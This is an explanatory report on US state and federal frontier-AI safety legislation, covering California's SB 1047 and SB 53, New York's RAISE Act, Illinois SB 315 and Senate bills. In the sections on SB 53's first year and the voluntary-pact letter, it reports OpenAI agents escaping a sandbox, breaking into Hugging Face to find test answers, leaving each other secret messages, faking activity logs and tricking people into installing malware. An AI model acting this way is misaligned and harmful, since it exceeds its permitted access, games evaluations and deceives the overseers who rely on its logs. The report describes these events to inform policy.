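The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered fine-tuned versions of these models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figures but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. The bill would therefore have stopped covering models of a given size once they cost less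 than those amounts to train.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with limited human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. Other harms of similar severity also counted.

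A developer's duties began before training. It had to secure the model against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down completely. The shutdown had to cover training, the model itself and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer also had to write and follow a safety and security protocol, and publish a redacted version. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance.

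Before releasing a model, or using it for anything except training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or put it to use.

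From 2026, an outside auditor with access to unredacted documents would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down those customers' work.

The attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum penalty would have been 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Courts could also have awarded damages and ordered a developer to change its conduct. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, they could have compared its protocol with those of companies with similarly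 powerful models.

### Amendments, supporters and opponents

Wiener had already weakened the bill considerably by then. The March 2024 version would have created a state entity to oversee the development of powerful models, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024). The final version would instead have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, mainly to approve regulations on thresholds and audits. Amendments in August also removed criminal penalties for false statements to the state, replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty of reasonable care, and stopped the attorney general from seeking penalties before a violation had caused harm or imminent danger.

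Anthropic had asked for several of these changes and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

Researchers were divided too. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. Eight California members of Congress from Wiener's party, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who represent parts of Silicon Valley, wrote to Newsom opposing the bill. They called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nancy Pelosi, whose House seat Wiener later ran for, also opposed the bill.

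The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate gave final approval 30 to 9 the next day, according to an encyclopedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 Assembly members and 27 senators. The Senate vote met that threshold, but the Assembly vote was six short, and the legislature never held an override vote.

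### The veto and Wiener's answer

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected to the bill's design, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces his objections at length. The bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and he thought it could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. The bill also set strict standards for even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it for sensitive or high-risk work. Newsom also wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

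Wiener replied the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He complained that Newsom had faulted the bill in his message both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had not raised these points while there was still time to amend it. He argued that the companies themselves acknowledged that the risks were real and growing, and that nobody could enforce their voluntary promises.

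Newsom's objection that the bill missed small but dangerous models was reasonable, but it probably did not decide his veto. SB 53, which he signed, misses them too, because it has the same compute threshold and applies most of its duties only to companies with large revenues. His argument for regulating how AI is used, like the British argument for regulating it "at the point of use", does not account for harm that a model causes before anyone puts it to use. His demand for evidence was a stronger objection, because in 2024 most of the evidence for models acting dangerously on their own came from experiments and forecasts.

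Industry opposition probably influenced the veto more than Newsom's message suggests. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections. Wiener's second bill also supports this reading, since it kept the threshold Newsom had criticized but removed the obligations companies disliked most.

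### The working group and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended that the state let companies design their own safety practices, require them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and arrange for others to check that evidence. It also compared AI companies to tobacco companies, which had hidden their own research on cancer.

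Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January as a narrower bill, with whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate passed this version unanimously in May. In July he added duties for AI developers that drew on the experts' recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

Several of the recommendations became law:

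- **Disclosure.** Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, and summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model.
- **Incident reporting.** The experts wanted mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. SB 53 accepts reports from any member of the public, though the state does not have to review those.
- **Marginal risk.** The experts advised focusing on dangers that earlier technologies, such as search engines, did not already pose. SB 53's exclusion for information available elsewhere follows this advice.

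SB 53 did not fully adopt two other recommendations. The experts warned against relying on a single threshold and wanted the state to be able to change both the numbers and the measures, but the bill allows the Department of Technology only to recommend new definitions to the legislature. The experts also called for outside assessments of companies' safety practices. The July version of the bill required yearly audits from 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow, according to an earlier *SB 53* analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Wiener dropped the audits in September.

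The September amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm, and kept companies' assessments of models in internal use out of public view. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported SB 53, while two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

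The Assembly passed the bill with 59 votes in favor, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*, which was 11 more than SB 1047 had received. The Senate's final vote, 29 to 8, was almost the same as the year before. Both bills had comfortable majorities, so Wiener's concessions mattered mainly because they secured the governor's signature.

### What SB 53 requires

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, protect unreleased models from theft, and manage the dangers of using models inside the company. They must review the framework every year. Companies below the revenue threshold only have to publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date, intended uses and any restrictions.

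Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries are normally due every three months and are confidential. False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless the company made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds for them.

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents, which developers have to report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger:

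1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behavior.

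Under the first item, a developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if someone gets hurt. The reports can also be very brief. They must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

Employees whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents have strong protection. If one of them shows in court that they were punished partly for reporting a danger, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. Other employees are covered by the general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law. An ordinary engineer who warned the state about a danger that broke no law might therefore have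 no protection. This gap helps explain the title of Winshell's (2025) article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

### What Wiener gave up

| Feature | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models and companies covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs, plus expensive fine-tuned versions | More than 10^26 operations; main duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue |
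| Safety plan | Had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Company sets most of the content but must follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release or use if an unreasonable risk remained | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer had to be able to shut a model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some events that only raised the risk of harm | Within 15 days, mostly for events that caused harm |
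| Whistleblowers | All employees, and contractors who worked on critical risks | Employees who manage the risk of critical incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| State oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Cloud companies | Had to check large customers | No duties |

The largest omission from SB 53 was SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. Under that duty, a court could have found a company's safety plan inadequate even if the company had followed it. A company with a weak plan complies with SB 53 as long as it publishes the required information and follows the plan.

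SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 in a few respects. Under SB 53, companies can be fined for a missing document or a broken promise even if nobody was harmed, whereas SB 1047's large penalties required harm or imminent danger. SB 1047 also had no equivalent to SB 53's regular summaries on internal use, which matter because companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them.

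### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of the leading companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the main change was that they now had to follow them. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not prohibit companies from weakening or abandoning promises to pause development if they approach certain danger levels. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all done so, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

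Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymized summary until 2027. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

The Assembly held that hearing because of the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had turned off some safety filters to measure how well its models could hack, and confined them to a test environment without internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. They carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future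 of Cybersecurity* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later.

An official from the Office of Emergency Services told the hearing that the attack did not meet the threshold for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or suffered injury, so only the item on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through its conditions in July and found each one uncertain:

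- It was unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI, because public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
- The exclusion for tests arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to produce hacking, not deception. KQED, by contrast, reported that the law expressly excluded this kind of test.
- It was hardest to show that the attack demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, since it caused little financial damage and no injuries.

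Later evidence strengthened the case on deception. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the agents' message board, and 700 joined the attack. The Office of Emergency Services had stated its view before the two groups published these findings. Even with this evidence, the third condition would be in dispute. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the state would often need the information in a report to judge whether the law required that report.

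Attorney General Rob Bonta, the only official who can seek fines under SB 53, has announced an investigation into the attack. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants California to strengthen SB 53. It has proposed that developers monitor their models for serious incidents and protect against model escapes throughout development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

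### Whether SB 1047 would have worked better

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right about the bill's reporting requirement. The bill's definition of an incident included critical failures of a company's controls and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. It did not require deception or exclude tests. But it did require that the event "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could still have argued that an attack with limited damage did not qualify.

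It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its ban on using dangerous models exempted reasonable evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing. The yearly audits it required might have found weaknesses in the test environment, and Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, argues that they could have led companies to take further precautions. An auditor would at least have had stronger rights than METR and Redwood. OpenAI limited those two groups to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

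Lofgren and Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna still thinks AI regulation belongs at the federal level. His preference is reasonable, particularly for national security, but Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law two years after the veto.

SB 53's supporters see it as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that the law will produce evidence for better policies later, and notes that it has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Cuéllar, a co-author, helped lead the working group, so the paper is partly defending an approach he helped design. Even so, it concludes that California must get more information about serious incidents and improve its ability to evaluate models.

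### Newsom returns to the vetoed ideas

On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, including parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He asked for recommendations on mandatory outside verification, emergency shutdowns and broader incident reporting. He also told agencies to speed up work on two recent laws about auditors. SB 813 sets up a system for approving organizations that can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors starting in 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

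The recommendations, released on November 18, go further than SB 1047, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set minimum safety standards for all AI companies, and independent experts would test models throughout training, development and release. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model. The state could also limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors without human input.

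Newsom's agencies cannot impose most of this on companies without new legislation. A California law usually takes effect the January after it passes, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to treat it as urgent. In February, Wiener had said that mandatory audits might return under the next governor. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any bill based on the recommendations.

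## The New York and Illinois laws and their authors

Senator Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat, introduced New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2025, six months after Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. The RAISE Act reused much of that bill. Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat who had worked in the technology industry, sponsored the act in the Assembly. Bores later ran for Congress and lost the 2026 primary. Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that copies most of California's SB 53 but adds the yearly audits that legislators in California and New York had dropped.

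### What New York's legislature passed

The first draft of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) was the strictest. It required a yearly outside audit and protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported dangers. Fines could reach 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and 15 percent for later violations.

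The sponsors removed the audit and the whistleblower protections before the final vote. They also replaced the percentage-based limits on fines with fixed limits of $10 million and $30 million. This raised the maximum fines for developers that had spent less than $200 million on computing and lowered them for those that had spent more.

The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. That version, a later print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's output. Developers had to write a safety protocol and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. They could not release or use a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical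 harm.

These duties closely resemble those in SB 1047. SB 53 could not have been their model, because Wiener did not add developer duties to that bill until July. The California State Senate's 2026 press release *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* describes the RAISE Act as building on SB 53, but that is true only of the text Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated afterwards.

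### Hochul's rewrite

Once SB 53 was law, opponents of the New York bill could point to a weaker alternative. Technology lobbyists argued that state laws should be uniform so that companies would know what to expect, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Hochul opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53 and at first treated it as her best offer, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). In her memorandum on the bill, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

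Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after the legislature agreed to replace most of it. The sponsors lost the ban on releasing dangerous models and the threshold based on computing costs. The main duties now apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. City & State pointed out that this leaves out companies that spend heavily on training but earn little, including some in China.

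The sponsors won several additions to California's text. Developers have 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical safety incident, counted from when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. Their safety frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle risks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law.

### How far New York goes beyond California

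Gounardes called the resulting law the strongest in the country. The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King concluded that it goes no further in substance than SB 53. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, partly supports both views.

New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, which limits the effect of its faster deadline. If July's attack on Hugging Face did not require a report in California, it probably would not have required one in New York either. The June 2025 version of New York's bill had a broader definition, similar to the one in SB 1047. The final law also has no whistleblower protections of its own.

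The new office is the more important difference. It can make regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, so New York could require more information from developers without passing another law. How much it will use this power is uncertain. When the office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

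Large developers must register with the office by January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect, and pay a share of the office's costs. In November 2026 the state attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

### Illinois passes SB 315

Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats from the suburbs north of Chicago, sponsored the Illinois bill, SB 315. It began in January 2025 as a placeholder, a nearly empty bill that legislators can fill in later. Edly-Allen filed the first of four amendments on May 11, 2026. The Senate passed the bill 52–5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110–0 on May 27, according to the legislative history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

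Leaders of both parties backed the bill. House Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch was its first House sponsor before handing it to Didech, and the Republican leaders of both chambers became chief co-sponsors. Few frontier AI bills have had such support, which helps explain how this one passed both chambers in just over two weeks.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which cites the governor's announcement. Under the General Assembly's official text, the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits start a year later.

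| Feature | California SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No ban | No release or use if risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
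| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| New whistleblower protections | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois also protects more whistleblowers than California does. Its general whistleblower law already covered any employee who tells a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law.

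### How the Illinois audit works

Illinois requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The first RAISE draft in New York had a provision with very similar wording, but it failed a year before the Illinois provision became law.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts on frontier model safety, but the act does not require a state license.

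The auditor follows generally accepted auditing standards and assesses whether the company has "substantially complied" with the part of the act that covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and honest public statements. The auditor does not have to check incident reporting, which is in a different part. The company must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, without redactions, but can require the auditor to read it on company premises and forbid note-taking.

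The audit report must describe and explain any material deviations, recommend improvements, and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can ask for the report but have a right only to the redacted version. The first RAISE draft would have let New York's attorney general see the full report.

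A company that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. A critical audit carries no penalty in itself and does not stop the company from releasing a model. But the attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, and the audit may provide the first evidence of a breach.

The audit makes SB 53's approach easier to enforce, but a developer that promises very little in its framework could still pass easily.

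### Bills that stalled

Despite the three state laws, most frontier bills do not seem to pass. Gluck and colleagues' figures imply that there were about six bills on frontier and foundation models in 2025, and only California and New York enacted frontier laws that year.

The Illinois bill SB3312 probably failed because its supporters had found another way to pass its main ideas, through SB 315. The two bills had the same title and many of the same provisions, including published frameworks, incident reports and fines. The Senate passed SB 315 on May 21, 2026, and the next day sent SB3312 back to the committee that assigns bills, where it stalled.

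SB 315 had returned to the same committee in April 2025 and stayed there for 13 months. It moved again only when legislative leaders wanted a bill they could use. SB 1047, which was vetoed, is a clearer example of defeat.

### The case against separate state rules

A company trains a frontier model once and releases it across the country, so it cannot easily follow one set of safety practices in Illinois and another in Ohio. The strictest state can therefore set the rule for everyone, including people who have no vote there. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as adding to an "emerging patchwork". Critics told Reed (2026) that the law would harm innovation (*Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*).

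The patchwork of state laws creates extra work for developers and states. A large developer must register in New York and Illinois, help pay for the administration of both laws, and report the same incident to authorities in three states. New York's regulations and later amendments elsewhere could make the laws less alike. Each state also needs secure systems for confidential reports and experts who understand the models. A single federal agency could probably do this work better than several small state offices.

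The laws' supporters answer that the states have created a common standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that all three laws use "the same core regulatory template". Where the laws differ, they mostly add duties rather than conflict, so a company that reports within 72 hours also meets California's usual 15-day deadline. Pritzker told the Daily Herald that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

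This is a good answer to the claim that companies cannot comply with all three laws, but a weaker one to the concern about expertise. States could reduce the duplication by sharing the reports they receive. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Keshav Narayan, 2026) proposes doing this through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York's law already lets its office pass reports to other government bodies. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own only if the federal law required audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires.

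The sponsors also want both a common standard across states and progressively stronger laws, which are hard to combine. Bores celebrated the RAISE Act as proof that SB 53 was "merely a first step", but if each new state goes further than the last, the common standard will keep changing. Uniform rules can still be strong. New York moved toward uniformity by cutting a stronger bill back toward California's law, but California could equally adopt Illinois's audits.

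### The call for a voluntary pact

On September 3, 2026, Bores, Gounardes, Didech, Edly-Allen and Wiener asked AI companies to go beyond anything in the laws they had sponsored. Their letter, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), calls on the companies to immediately negotiate with one another a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework that third parties could verify. The companies would work together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable systems.

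The letter followed new reports about how OpenAI's agents had coordinated their attack on Hugging Face. The legislators also mentioned agents that had tried to trick people into installing malicious software. According to the California State Senate, OpenAI was introducing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company classed as "critical".

The legislators turned to a voluntary agreement because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They insisted that it would not replace state, federal or international measures. All three legislatures had finished their main sessions for the year, which supports the legislators' reasoning. A state law would also have been a poor way to slow an industry that operates in many countries.

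The letter leaves the companies to decide how to measure the pace of development, how much to slow it, who would verify compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. It also does not mention antitrust law, which could be a problem if competitors agree to delay their products.

None of the leading laboratories appears to have answered the letter publicly, but some had already discussed the idea. In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking the U.S. government to support an international framework for slowing development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view among AI developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary but no company could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. A pact would address that problem if every leading company joined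 and could trust the checks on the others.

OpenAI's response to the petition, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was more cautious than the legislators' request. The company accepted that the world might need to pace AI development "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, whereas the legislators wanted companies to begin without waiting for governments.

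## Cross-party bills in the US Senate

Small bipartisan groups of US senators have proposed federal rules for frontier AI since 2023. Some of their proposals were stricter than any state law, but none reached a vote of the full Senate. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework

In 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. At the subcommittee's hearing on May 16, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licenses. In July, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned the subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks.

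The two senators published a short outline of a law on September 8, 2023. Under it, an independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would need to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents. The body could audit applicants. The outline also covered lawsuits by people harmed by AI, export controls, labels for AI-generated content and protections for children.

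At a hearing four days later, Brad Smith of Microsoft supported licensing. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said uncontrollable general AI was science fiction. Other critics suspected that the largest companies liked licensing because they could afford it and smaller rivals could not. The danger to smaller rivals was real, because the outline had no compute or revenue threshold to exempt them.

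Blumenthal and Hawley never turned the whole outline into a bill. They had already introduced a bill on one part of it, which would stop AI companies from claiming Section 230 immunity, the protection websites have from liability for what their users post. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass that bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it by objecting.

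### Schumer's forums and roadmap

Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, was Senate majority leader in 2023 and so decided which bills came to the floor. Between September and December, he ran nine "AI Insight Forums" with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They held the forums instead of ordinary hearings and closed them to the press and the public. More than 60 senators attended the first, where the guests included Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. When Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, all the guests raised their hands.

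Schumer argued that senators needed to learn about the technology before they could legislate, and he was right that few of them knew the subject well. Hawley objected to taking advice from the largest technology companies in private, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, also criticized the secrecy. The forums produced no bill text for senators to amend, and guests could agree that government should act without specifying how.

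One of the last two forums, in December, was about extreme risks. The four senators published their roadmap in May 2024. It called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defense. On catastrophic risk, the roadmap asked committees to work out when the law should require companies to test models before release, but it did not propose an answer itself.

The roadmap therefore left the hardest question to committee chairs less than six months before an election. The Commerce Committee approved a bill on AI innovation and accountability by John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but it did not become law. Democrats lost their majority in November, and Thune replaced Schumer as majority leader in January 2025.

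### The 2024 framework on extreme risks

Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (both Republicans), Jack Reed (a Democrat) and Angus King (an independent who sits with the Democrats) sent Schumer's group a narrower framework in April 2024. It dealt only with AI's potential to help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. It covered models trained with more than about 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for work in those fields.

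The framework had controls at three stages:

- **Hardware.** Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power for AI would vet their customers and report large purchases.
- **Development.** Developers would notify the government before training a frontier model and protect the model against theft.
- **Deployment.** Developers would need a license before release. A low-risk model might qualify for open release, while a more dangerous one might be limited to certain users or uses.

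The senators first listed the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency and a coordinating body of existing agencies as possible regulators. Their bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, would create an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models before release. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, joined as a fifth sponsor.

They introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, eight months after the framework. It went to the Commerce Committee and lapsed when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025, the day Romney's term also ended. Two weeks was too little time to pass it, so the bill mainly served as a draft for others to take up.

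### How S. 2938 would work

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Senate, 2025) on September 29, 2025. The bill dropped the licensing body and most of the consumer rules in their 2023 outline. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The department runs the national laboratories, which have long experience with nuclear weapons and classified research.

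The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California's SB 53. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if a congressional resolution approving it became law. The threshold would therefore be much harder to update than the EU's.

Anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use would have to take part in the program and give the secretary whatever material the program needs. This could include the system's code, training data and weights. In 2023 the leading companies refused to give their weights to the British government.

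Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying with both duties. Deployment means giving anyone outside the company access, so it includes selling a service and publishing a model's weights. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million per day, with no upper limit, whereas the New York and Illinois laws cap fines at $3 million for a repeat violation.

The program would offer classified tests, in which expert teams would try to defeat a system's safeguards, and would arrange independent assessments where feasible. It would look for "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, use as a weapon by an enemy, threats to critical infrastructure, systems that deceive their operators, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labor market. Each participating company would receive a report on the risks and safeguards the tests identified.

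Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight, and update the recommendation at least once a year. The recommendation would have to cover standards, certification, licensing and the monitoring of AI hardware. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

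### Arguments over S. 2938

Supporters mostly value the information the program would give the government. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Its commentary *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises the bill for requiring disclosure before release and for taking superintelligence seriously. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed bipartisan support for "rules of the road" after a year in which Congress had debated whether to eliminate AI regulation (MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). Hawley later made a more modest argument in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), saying that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to make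 sure it continued.

Opponents see the bill as a barrier to new products. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that it would take time and money away from keeping America's lead in AI. The article quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

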